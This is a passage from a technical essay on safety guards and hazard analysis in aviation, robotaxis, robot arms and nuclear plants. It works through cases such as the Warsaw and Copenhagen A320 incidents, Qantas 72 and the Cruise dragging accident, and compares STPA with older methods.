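Gautham et al. (2022), in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, use STPA to derive monitors that check such constraints while a system is running. They note that braking at a given moment may prevent a collision on a dry road but come too late on snow. A monitor that does not observe the road surface cannot distinguish the two cases. They also acknowledge that some constraints cannot be enforced. A monitor may still detect a violation, which helps if there is time to respond.

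The guard can follow only two of the delivery robot's seven constraints by itself. Engineers could add a third by running the motor's power supply through the guard, so that the controller could no longer drive the motor against the brake. The guard could follow a fourth by keeping the robot out of the aisle when there is no room on the far side, but it would need a sensor to detect that. The other three depend on the operator and the forklift drivers, and the guard cannot make a driver slow down.

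The same limit applies to MammoBot. An interlock can keep the X-ray off until the arms are still, but it cannot ensure that a patient has understood an instruction. The researchers would require the patient to confirm important instructions before the procedure continues, but a patient can confirm an instruction they have misunderstood.

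## When the guard misreads the situation: three Airbus cases

A guard often cannot measure the condition its rule is about, so engineers choose something measurable that nearly always goes with it. An airliner, for example, has no sensor for "on the ground", so its computers use switches in the landing gear that respond when the aircraft's weight compresses the shock absorbers, a signal engineers call weight on wheels. They can also use the speed of the wheels or the height above the runway. The guard acts on these measurements even when they don't match the aircraft's true state.

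Sensor readings did not match the aircraft's actual situation on three Airbus flights that investigators have examined in detail. Two were landings by the A320, a short-haul jet, at Warsaw in 1993 and Copenhagen in 2022, where weight on the wheels was used to indicate that the aircraft had landed. In the third, in 2008, an A330 was cruising off Western Australia when a faulty unit sent its computers false readings of the angle at which the wings met the air. The protective rules in these aircraft run on computers that also help to control the aircraft, so they are less separate than a guard on its own circuit, but they depend on their sensors in the same way.

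### Why the A320 checks that it is on the ground

An A320 uses ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes to slow down after landing. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wings and remove their lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn part of the engines' airflow forwards.

Spoilers and reversers are dangerous if they open fully in flight. In May 1991, a reverser on a Boeing 767 deployed in mid-air without a command from the crew. According to the Danish Accident Investigation Board's *Serious incident to CS-TNV* (2024), that accident led to new regulations and to an additional, independent lock on the A320's reversers. The A320's computers also had their own rules for when each device could work. On the aircraft that landed at Warsaw, the rules were:

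| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main shock absorbers compressed, or the wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both main shock absorbers compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both sides turning faster than 80 per cent of a calculated reference speed |

The reversers can be released only when both legs of the landing gear signal weight, which makes the condition an AND gate. One switch that wrongly signals weight in flight cannot release them, but one that fails to signal weight after landing can hold them back. The AND gate therefore makes release in flight, the more dangerous error, less common, but it makes failure to release after landing more common.

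A shock absorber counted as compressed only under a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. The aircraft at Warsaw weighed about 58,900 kilograms, so its two main legs together had to carry at least 21 per cent of its weight. An aircraft that lands fast can roll for some time before its legs carry that much, because its wings are still producing lift. The crew could not override the rule for the spoilers or the reversers.

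### Warsaw, 1993: on the runway but too light

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt approached Warsaw with 70 people on board as a storm front crossed the airport. Crews who had just landed reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The pilots added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed, and banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. But the wind shifted behind them, and at touchdown the tailwind was about 18 knots, against a limit of 10. The aircraft touched down at a ground speed of 170 knots.

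Because of the bank, the right wheels came down first.

| Seconds after first contact | Metres from the start of the runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | The right shock absorber compresses |
| 4 | 1,113 | The pilot selects full reverse |
| 9 | 1,525 | The left shock absorber compresses |
| 11 | 1,680 | The spoilers are fully up |
| 14 | 1,900 | The reversers reach full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | The aircraft leaves the end of the runway at 72 knots |

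The pilot tried the wheel brakes soon after the aircraft first touched the runway and, when they did not work, asked the other pilot for help. The brakes began to work about four seconds after the left landing gear touched down. The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway and caught fire. The accident killed one passenger and the captain in the right-hand seat, who was in command.

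During the nine seconds between the two contacts, the wings' lift kept weight off the left leg. The spoilers could have removed that lift and put weight on the leg, but the rule prevented them from deploying until the leg carried weight. The alternative condition, wheel speed, was not met either, because it also required the wheels on both sides to be turning.

The Polish investigating commission attributed the accident to the crew's decisions and actions. It found that the pilots had good reason to abandon the landing and could still have done so. Their display showed the tailwind, although the control tower's wind readings were out of date. The commission also found that the design of the braking systems affected what the crew could do, and that the manual did not explain how much extra runway a faster landing needs. Water on the runway and worn tyres made braking harder.

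The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. During the nine seconds, the aircraft slowed by about 0.9 metres per second every second. From then until the end of the runway, the figure was about 1.9. If the aircraft had slowed at the higher rate from its first contact, at 170 knots or 87.5 metres per second, its stopping distance would have been:

- 87.5² / (2 × 1.9) ≈ 2,010 metres

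It had 2,030 metres of runway left at that point, so it might just have stopped in time. A similar calculation for a landing 20 knots slower, with the same nine-second delay, gives about 1,900 metres. Both calculations assume better braking on the wet runway than was likely, and the first also ignores the weaker grip of the brakes while the wings still carry weight. But they suggest that either an earlier release or a normal landing speed could have kept the aircraft on the runway or close to it. One can therefore accept the commission's criticism of the crew and still criticise the rule.

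A rule that accepted one compressed leg, or a lighter load, would have released the spoilers and reversers sooner, but it would also have released them more readily during a bounce, when an aircraft touches the runway and leaves it again. On the A320 that landed at Copenhagen 29 years later, the reversers still needed both legs compressed to open. That aircraft bounced, and the problem was in closing the reversers.

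### Copenhagen, 2022: a bounce at the wrong moment

On 8 April 2022, an A320 from Lisbon with 109 people on board landed on a wet runway in gusts of up to 31 knots. The commander pulled the thrust levers to full reverse as the left wheels first touched. About two seconds later, the commander was uncomfortable with the aircraft's attitude and pushed the levers fully forward to take off again. The right engine's reverser closed and the engine accelerated, but the left engine's reverser stayed open.

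Each engine has a computer that opens and closes its reverser. On this type of engine, the CFM56, the rule for closing had two branches:

- If the pilot moves the lever forward while both shock absorbers are compressed, the computer sends a command to close. It holds, or latches, that command for eight seconds or until all the reverser's doors have closed, even if the aircraft leaves the ground.
- If the pilot moves the lever forward while either absorber is extended, the computer waits until both are compressed before it starts closing the reverser. It stops again as soon as one extends.

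The latch deals with a known hazard. In 1978, the crew of a Boeing 737 at Cranbrook, Canada, had already opened the reversers when they saw a snow sweeper on the runway and tried to take off again. Liftoff interrupted the closing of one reverser, and the aircraft crashed. Canada later required manufacturers to show that an aircraft could land, open its reversers, close them again and take off. Airbus considered this situation when it designed the A320, although European certification did not require this at the time.

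But the situation Airbus considered began with the aircraft firmly on the ground. At Copenhagen, the left shock absorber extended briefly just as the levers moved forward. The two engines receive their signals through separate chains of computers, which do not process them at exactly the same time. The right engine's computer registered "ground" and latched its command, while the left engine's computer registered "air" and did not. The aircraft touched down twice more, for about two seconds and then half a second, but the Danish board concluded that the left reverser did not have enough time to close.

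Separate chains prevent one fault from disabling both reversers, but here they also allowed the two engines to respond differently to the same bounce. According to Airbus's analysis, the right reverser could just as easily have stayed open instead of the left.

The evidence for this explanation is strong but indirect. The flight recorder stored the lever position only once a second and the ground signal four times a second, and from only one of the two chains, so investigators could not confirm the exact timing. But the recordings show the lever movement and the bounce at about the same time, and a test computer given that combination did not latch the command. Neither engine's computer had stored a fault. The left reverser's parts showed no relevant defects, and its actuators could close against about 50 per cent more force than they had faced. The Danish Accident Investigation Board agreed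 with Airbus that the software's logic was the only likely explanation.

### What the other protections did

With one engine at full power and the other at idle with its reverser open, the aircraft veered left. It crossed the runway edge about 1 foot above the ground, according to Airbus' *Thrust Reverser Selection is a Decision to Stop*. The commander used up to 55 per cent of the available right rudder, which was not enough to hold the aircraft straight. The crew managed to climb. They shut down the left engine at about 1,200 feet and landed safely on another runway, and nobody was hurt.

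A second protective rule holds an engine at idle when the computer detects that its reverser is open at the wrong time. Without this rule, the left engine would have accelerated and pushed backwards while the other pushed forwards. The board considers that the rule prevented the incident from escalating. The rule responds to an open reverser whatever the cause, so it did not depend on anyone having foreseen the bounce.

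The rule for the pilots' display was less helpful. When one engine produces much more thrust than the other, a marker normally shows the pilots how to use the rudder for the best climb. The display's software removed this marker while the reverser was open and the engine was held at idle, which was when the pilots needed it most. The marker came back only after the crew shut the engine down.

### A procedure as part of the protection

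The airline's procedures required pilots to stop on the runway once they had selected reverse. Both pilots knew this, but they believed that selecting full power would always close the reversers, and the commander was not aware of having selected reverse or of having touched down. The board therefore considers the decision a mistake, not a deliberate violation. It adds that pilots can find it hard to tell from sight and motion alone whether an aircraft has landed.

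To find out how often this happens, Airbus examined data from 3.4 million A320-family flights by 31 operators. On about one flight in a million, the crew had aborted the landing after selecting reverse and touching the ground. Across the whole fleet, this comes to about one a month. The estimate is uncertain because that rate implies only three or four events in the data, but it was higher than Airbus had expected.

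The rate also helps explain how the weakness stayed hidden. A320s with CFM56 engines entered service in 1988 and had made more than 95 million flights by the time of the incident. At one per million, their crews would have aborted about 95 landings after selecting reverse. Airbus had no earlier report of a computer failing to command a reverser to close during such a landing. The fault occurs only when a bounce coincides with the lever movement, so dozens of aborted landings could pass without revealing it. Each would also have given the crew the impression that full power reliably closes the reversers.

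Such mistakes have continued. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) describes a landing at Corfu in June 2024 in which an A320 commander began a go-around without realising that reverse thrust was already selected. The commander then moved the thrust levers from full power to full reverse, back to full power and then to reverse again. The aircraft stopped about 340 metres before the end of the runway.

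In response to the Copenhagen incident, Airbus made the instruction to stop more prominent in its manual and planned two software changes, one to improve the logic for closing the reversers and another to keep the rudder marker on the display. The Danish board recommended that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) require the first change on the CFM56-5B, the engine version on most of the affected aircraft. In an April 2024 reply, included in its *Annual Safety Recommendations Review* (2025), EASA said that about 3,700 aircraft had these engines. Their engine computers follow two standards, and EASA expected the new software for one of them to be certified during 2027, five years after the incident.

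EASA had given Airbus time for a thorough review partly because a modification could introduce a new safety problem. The board accepted that better adherence to the procedure would help, but considered the software change the most effective barrier. A crew could still be forced to take off again after selecting reverse, for example because of a vehicle on the runway.

### Qantas 72, 2008: a false reading that passed the check

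The protection in the third case guards against a stall. The angle of attack is the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface and the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. When the A330's flight control computers detect a dangerously high angle of attack, they lower the nose, even against the pilot's command.

Three separate units supply the computers with the angle of attack and other flight data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of these units began to send short bursts of wrong values, or spikes. *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), concludes that the unit had probably attached the label for one kind of data to the value of another, so the computers could receive a correct value for some other measurement as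 an angle of attack. The unit's built-in tests did not mark the data as invalid.

The flight control computers had a check for such errors. As FlightGlobal describes it, they compared the angles from all three units. If the values differed significantly, the computers memorised the last valid one for 1.2 seconds. This was enough to get past a single short spike, but not a second spike that arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended. The sequence is easier to follow with invented angles:

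| Time | Faulty unit | Other two units | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2° | 2° | Uses 2° |
| First spike | 50° | 2° | Rejects 50° and memorises 2° |
| Next 1.2 seconds | Back to 2° | 2° | Keeps using the memorised 2° |
| Second spike, as the period ends | 50° | 2° | Treats the spike as valid |

The check did not start again for the second spike, so the computers acted as if the aircraft were close to a stall. They pushed the nose down to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The pilot pulled the control stick fully back, but the computers at first blocked the command, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* (2025). Less than three minutes later, the aircraft pitched down again and lost another 400 feet. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had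 been sitting without their seat belts fastened.

The ATSB reported during the investigation that the other two units worked correctly throughout, so the aircraft had enough correct information to reject the spike. An analyst who assumed that three units protect against any single wrong reading would have drawn an AND gate, but the algorithm let a single unit's wrong data through for one particular pattern of spikes. A fourth unit would not have fixed this if the computers had kept the same algorithm.

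### Two analyses that did not include the spike

Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* lists the contributing factors found by the investigation, two of which concern safety analysis. The data unit's manufacturer did not identify the spikes as a possible failure mode in its FMEA or its other development work. When Airbus assessed the safety of the flight control software during its development in the early 1990s, it did not fully consider the effects of frequent spikes.

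Either analysis could have stopped the sequence of events. If the unit's manufacturer had known about the spikes, it could have designed a test to detect them. If Airbus had considered repeated spikes, it could have designed an algorithm to reject them, even without knowing why a unit might produce them.

Investigators knew of only three such failures in more than 128 million hours of operation by units of this type, but two of the three involved the unit in this case. The ATSB concluded that this unit probably had a marginal hardware weakness, which some rare event then triggered. The average failure rate for all units therefore understated the risk from this one. The pitch-down was the only known example of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, partly because the spikes had to come 1.2 seconds apart to cause it.

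Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that it could no longer respond to spikes in this way. At Airbus's request, the manufacturer of the data units also made them better at detecting errors in the data they send. The algorithm change is more general because it also protects against spikes whose causes nobody has identified.

Changing such software carries its own risks. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) examines the upset of a JetBlue A320 at 35,000 feet on 30 October 2025, in which 22 people received minor injuries. A recent software update may have made the aircraft vulnerable to disruption by cosmic radiation. The suspected cause differs from that of the Qantas accident, but the incident illustrates why EASA was cautious about changing the reverser logic quickly.

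### How well the critique fits each case

The four types of unsafe control action from STPA apply to all three cases, but only one of them began with a broken part.

| Case | Protective command | How it was unsafe | Part that broke its specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Release the spoilers and reversers | Too late | None |
| Copenhagen | Close the left reverser | Stopped too soon | None |
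| Qantas 72 | Lower the nose | Given when the aircraft was not near a stall | One of three data units |

Leveson's argument fits Warsaw and Copenhagen well. The landing gear switches measured the load correctly, so more reliable switches would have sent the same signals. The computers also followed their rules, but the process model behind those rules wrongly assumed that an aircraft that has landed soon puts weight on both legs, and that an aircraft leaving the ground has first been firmly on it.

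The crews at Warsaw and Copenhagen did break their specifications, the first by landing with too much tailwind and the second by taking off again after selecting reverse. If pilots count as components, neither case is a pure interaction accident. STAMP, however, treats pilots as controllers, so a STAMP analysis also covers their process models. At Warsaw, the first touch gave the crew the false impression that both legs were down, while the aircraft's computers still registered flight. At Copenhagen, the commander believed the aircraft was still in the air when deciding to abort, but the computers had already registered the ground. Calling the pilots' actions errors is accurate, but it does not explain why, in both cases, their belief about whether the aircraft had landed was the opposite of what the guard registered.

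The older methods could have found these situations. A HAZOP team could have applied "late" to the release of the spoilers, or "part of" to a landing on both legs, and identified what happened at Warsaw. At Copenhagen, the designers already knew about the hazard and had a rule for it, but they had described the situation too narrowly. The Danish board proposed adding a bounced landing to the situations that manufacturers must evaluate for future aircraft. This lengthens the list, although the new entry describes a context rather than the failure of a part.

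Qantas 72 is a weaker example for the critique because a data unit failed, and the FMEA, which is meant to find such failures, was incomplete. But the flight computers' response is the kind of problem Leveson describes, because the algorithm worked as designed, but the design was unsafe for that pattern of data. An STPA team could have listed "the computers lower the nose when the aircraft is not near a stall" without knowing about spikes. To find the flaw, it would still have had to ask what happens when a second wrong value arrives at the end of the 1.2 seconds.

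None of the three crews could simply overrule the guard. At Warsaw an override might have released the spoilers several seconds earlier, and on Qantas 72 the pilot was right to pull the nose up. It is less clear that an override would have helped at Copenhagen, because the crew did not know the reverser was open until an alert appeared during the climb. An override would also let a mistaken pilot open the reversers in flight or stall the aircraft, the hazards these rules exist to prevent. Accident reports alone cannot settle that trade-off, because flights on which a guard correctly refused a pilot's command are usually not investigated.

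## When the protective action causes the harm: stopping and pulling over

A guard can read its sensors correctly and still cause harm if its intervention is dangerous in that situation. Most guards rely on one fallback, usually stopping. Stopping was unsafe for the delivery robot in the forklift aisle, but engineers tend to treat it as safe everywhere because a stationary machine can't run into anything.

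Makers of self-driving cars use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the definition is weaker than the name suggests. The industry standard requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so a car that stops across the entrance to a fire station could meet it.

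Fallbacks need their own hazard analysis because they run when something has already gone wrong. Sensors may be blocked, and people may be where they normally are not. Designers also have little experience with these situations. The robotaxi company Cruise had driven more than five million miles before one of its cars first injured a pedestrian, so it had almost no real examples of what a car should do after injuring someone.

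### The Cruise accident of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m., an empty one was waiting at a red light, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. The light turned green, both cars set off, and a pedestrian began to cross the far side of the junction against the signal. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed in a report that Cruise (2024) released in redacted form. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

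| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
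| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 6 metres further on | 0 |

The car accelerated while she crossed its lane because the software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car reached her path. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The software was tracking both her and the Nissan, but it did not account for a collision between them, so it did not predict that she might end up back in the car's lane.

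The software began to lose track of her within a second of the Nissan hitting her. It last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the car hit her. It braked because it detected something in the road ahead, but too late to slow the car by more than 0.5 mph before the impact.

Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided this collision either. Koopman objects that California law requires drivers to take care and slow down for a pedestrian in a crossing. He adds that, by Exponent's own calculation, braking at the moment she landed would have barely avoided contact. They agree about the second movement. Exponent says an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

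### Why the car moved again

After a collision, the software could either make an emergency stop, leaving the car where it was, or pull over to the outermost lane, depending partly on where the impact was. Most of the pedestrian was hidden from the car's lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light, so they could detect only her raised leg. The software therefore estimated that she was beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over.

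The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not classify the car's position as an acceptable stopping place. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, although the wrong label was arguably a fault in the map data.

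In STPA's terms, the command to pull over was an unsafe control action because the software issued it in the wrong context, while a person was underneath the car. The software lacked reliable feedback about where she was, though several signals could have served as a warning. Running over her had triggered the anti-lock brakes, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software had also been tracking a pedestrian who then disappeared from its model a few metres from the car.

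Cruise's remote assistance staff could have supplied the feedback too. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had stopped for only a twentieth of a second and was moving again 1.83 seconds after the impact. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote help is justified after a collision, even if the car blocks the road.

The rule would have been unsafe even with better detection of the impact's location. When choosing its response to a collision, the software treated any object that was not a vehicle as a possible person. The rule therefore allowed the car to drive on after hitting a person with its side, although someone hit that way can also end up under a wheel. Koopman proposes a stricter rule, under which the car may not move until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the car, is unambiguous.

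A different protective rule ended the dragging. Cruise ranked malfunctions in five levels according to how well the car could still drive. At the lowest level the car kept working for the day, at the middle level it pulled over, and at the highest it stopped quickly in its lane. The pedestrian's body obstructed a rear wheel, and the mismatch between the wheels' rotations triggered one of the levels that bring the car to a halt. Without that stop, the pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The rule worked even though no one had foreseen a trapped pedestrian, but it responded to the car's condition, not hers, and would not have stopped the car if the wheels had turned freely.

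Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response to complaints about earlier robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic. The published parts of the investigation do not confirm this. If it is right, Cruise reduced the hazard of blocking traffic but introduced a hazard from the pull-over itself.

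### What Cruise changed

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. The recall notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2023), describes the defect as a collision detection system that could wrongly make a car pull over after a crash. According to Cruise, the updated software would have kept the car stationary in this accident.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not told the state's vehicle regulator about the dragging. Cruise then paused all its driving on public roads and created the post of chief safety officer. Several senior managers, including the chief executive, left the company.

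The update addresses the pull-over but not the other missed signals. In its public account, Cruise does not mention any new way of detecting a person under the car. Such detection matters less if the car stays still after every collision of this kind, because it then avoids dragging the person wherever they are. Rescuers also needed the car to stay still, and asked the remote staff to immobilise it while they freed the pedestrian.

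### A stopped arm can keep crushing someone

Staying still may be the wrong response for a robot arm that has pinned someone against a wall or table. Many arms have brakes that engage when the power goes off, to keep the arm from falling. An emergency stop that cuts the power therefore locks the arm in place while it is still pressing on the person.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a person's chest resists like a spring, with 25 newtons of force for every millimetre the arm pushes in. If the arm stops after 10 millimetres, it presses with 250 newtons, roughly the weight of a 25-kilogram load. A guard that reacts faster might stop the arm after 4 millimetres, which reduces the force to 100 newtons. In both cases, the force remains until somebody or something moves the arm back.

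Designers could give the guard a second intervention, backing the arm away after contact. This works if the arm retraces its path and nothing else has moved into it. It fails if the person's sleeve has caught on the gripper, or if their hand is between two joints that close as the arm retreats. It also needs power, which an emergency stop may have cut.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots, required manufacturers to make it possible to move a robot's joints without drive power in an emergency, by one person where practicable. The instructions also had to warn that gravity and releasing the brakes can create further hazards. An arm pressing down on someone may drop further when a rescuer releases its brake, so rescuers need to know which joint to release and how to support the arm first.

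### When hundreds of cars stop at once

Stopping can also be safe for one machine but harmful when many do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asked a remote worker to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the answer.

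Waymo (2026) told California's public utilities commission, which regulates paid rides, that this worked without notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive much faster than usual and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

A small excess of requests is enough to cause long waits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number to 25, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. The analyst who approved the wait for a single car may have assumed that a worker would be free. But the power cut makes many cars ask for help at once, so their requests are not independent,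 just as two switches do not fail independently when water gets into both.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at least 63 according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. The 1,593 stops include ordinary traffic delays, so the figure overstates how many cars were stuck because of dark signals.

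The number of stops says little about the harm, which depended on where the cars were. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three incidents that affected the fire department:

- A Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire, and a dispatcher who called Waymo for help was still on hold about ten minutes later.
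- Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a third car to let more crews in.

City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times that afternoon and evening, for a total of more than two and a half hours. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The agency cautions that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that its staff probably undercounted the incidents because they had more urgent work.

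These delays show a second shared dependency. The remote staff were meant to get the cars moving, and the emergency line was meant to help when that failed, but the same event overloaded both. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes another interaction, in which some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that handles each car separately.

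Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as without power, so that cars there ask for help less often. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company plans for its cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queues, but it also removes some of the human checks. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which Waymo offers as evidence that they can manage. That total does not measure how the cars would have done without help at the junctions where they asked for it.

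Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that its current rulemaking should address. The city disagreed and asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a fleet, and joint exercises to test them. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should also demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights, so cars might be unable to reach remote staff.

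A similar event happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously And No One Really Knows* (Spooky, 2026) cites the city's traffic police as saying that more than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped that evening. Some passengers stayed inside for up to 90 minutes because they could not open the doors or were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The cause was still unclear when the article appeared nine days later, so a protective rule may or may not have stopped the cars. Even so, the case shows that a car stopped in a traffic lane can leave its passengers without a safe way out.

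### A fixed fallback or a clever one

Engineers can accept all these cases and still argue that a fixed fallback is right more often than one that depends on the situation. The Cruise accident supports this argument. The car dragged the pedestrian because its software could choose between two responses and had to rely on its sensors when they were least reliable. A rule to stay still after any collision with a possible person would not have depended on the location of the impact or the map.

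The rarity of the exceptions also favours a fixed rule. Suppose, as an invented example, that staying still is right after 990 of 1,000 collisions and moving is right after the other 10. A fixed rule of staying still will make 10 wrong stops. A system that recognises all 10 exceptions but also moves wrongly in 2 per cent of the ordinary cases will make about 20 dangerous movements. It does worse than the fixed rule unless a wrong stop causes, on average, at least twice as much harm as a wrong movement. A more complex fallback therefore has to be very accurate in ordinary cases before it is an improvement.

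The calculation also shows that the better default depends on how often each situation occurs and how much harm each error does, which the reply leaves out. When an arm works close to a wall, contact may often leave a person pinned, so backing away may be the better default. Analysts have to work this out for each machine and place rather than choose a stop merely because it is the simplest command.

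Even a well-chosen default needs an override. This can be a remote worker who must confirm that the way is clear before a car that has hit someone moves again, or a brake release on a robot arm that a bystander can reach. Koopman thinks a safety driver in the car would have prevented the dragging and many of the less serious stoppages. Each of these relies on a person being available, and San Francisco's dispatchers found that this can fail quickly when every car needs someone at the same time.

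## Does STPA find what the older methods miss?

After an accident, analysts can easily show that STPA would have listed the command that caused it. A fairer test is whether analysts who don't know about the accident would list that command, and whether a team using FMEA, fault trees or HAZOP on the same design would miss it. Researchers have run only a few such tests, most of them small.

### An experiment with 21 students

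*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees at the University of Stuttgart. The subjects were 16 master's and five bachelor's students with some experience of embedded software. Only five of them had a background in safety analysis. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of seven and gave them three systems to analyse: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and the device that warns pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft.

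Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, so no method was used only by the ablest group or only on the easiest system. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to apply it. The group then agreed on one list of safety requirements for the software. The table gives the averages.

| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
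| Share of the types of requirement covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time taken | 88 min | 94 min | 116 min |

STPA was significantly more effective than FMEA (p = 0.021) and fault trees (p = 0.001), but it also took significantly longer (p = 0.006 and 0.002, respectively). In questionnaires, the students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

The paper reports no standardised effect size. From its means and standard deviations, STPA's lead over FMEA in the first row works out to about 3.3 standard deviations, which would be very large in most experiments. But each method's average comes from only three lists, so the standard deviations are very uncertain.

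Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that FMEA and fault trees are more efficient than STPA, but they measured efficiency only by the time taken. STPA took 23 per cent longer than FMEA and produced 36 per cent more requirements, so it produced slightly more per minute. The STPA groups finished, on average, only four minutes before the two-hour limit, so they might have listed more requirements with more time.

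The researchers call the measure in the first row recall, which normally means the share of the real items that someone found, but here the total was whatever the students had reported. The three averages add up to 100 per cent, as they would if the researchers had put the three lists end to end. The result therefore shows that STPA produced the longest lists, but not how many necessary requirements it missed, or whether it found the ones that the other methods missed. In the second row, the researchers sorted requirements into types partly by Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may favour STPA.

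The experiment tested beginners after two hours of training, so it cannot show what experts would produce. FMEA relies on knowing how parts fail, as an engineer who has worked on brakes for 20 years does. The students didn't have that knowledge, so the experiment may have understated what FMEA can do in practice.

### Two real events at nuclear plants

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, compared six methods on control systems from nuclear plants. Two of the systems had already caused trouble at real plants. EPRI's engineers described the work to advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at a meeting transcribed in NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

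In one case, a plant needed four pumps to supply enough cooling water at full power. A communication module in the pumps' control system failed, and technicians opened the cabinet to replace it. They dropped a screw, which short-circuited the board that held both this module and a second one. With both modules dead, valves at the outlets of working pumps closed, as they were designed to do when they lost their signal, and the plant shut down.

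EPRI's fault tree showed that losing certain pairs of control components could disable several pumps at once, which surprised the engineers because the system had so much redundancy. Using HAZOP, they then found the shared board by considering what would happen if a module had no signal. Their own FMEA had omitted the board, although its analysts had about 30 years of experience. Two of the older methods therefore revealed what a third had missed. But the engineers already knew about the event when they tried HAZOP, so they knew what they hoped to find.

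The other system was an emergency pump, driven by a steam turbine, that supplies water to the reactor. During a test, operators gave the command to start and the pump shut itself off. They tried two or three times with the same result. The sequence was:

- The closed steam valve leaked, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute. The control room displayed the flow of water but not the turbine's speed, so the operators did not know.
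- At the start command, the steam valve began to open. The pump's controller recognised the command only when a switch showed that the valve was 17 per cent open.
- A protective rule cut off the steam if the turbine passed 1,000 revolutions per minute before the controller had recognised a command.
- A turbine starting from rest could not reach that speed in time to trigger the rule, but one already turning at 700 could.

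The rule was a guard for the turbine, but it disabled equipment meant to protect the reactor. A leaking valve is a defect, so the case is not a pure interaction accident. But the designers knew such valves leak and wrote the rule for that reason.

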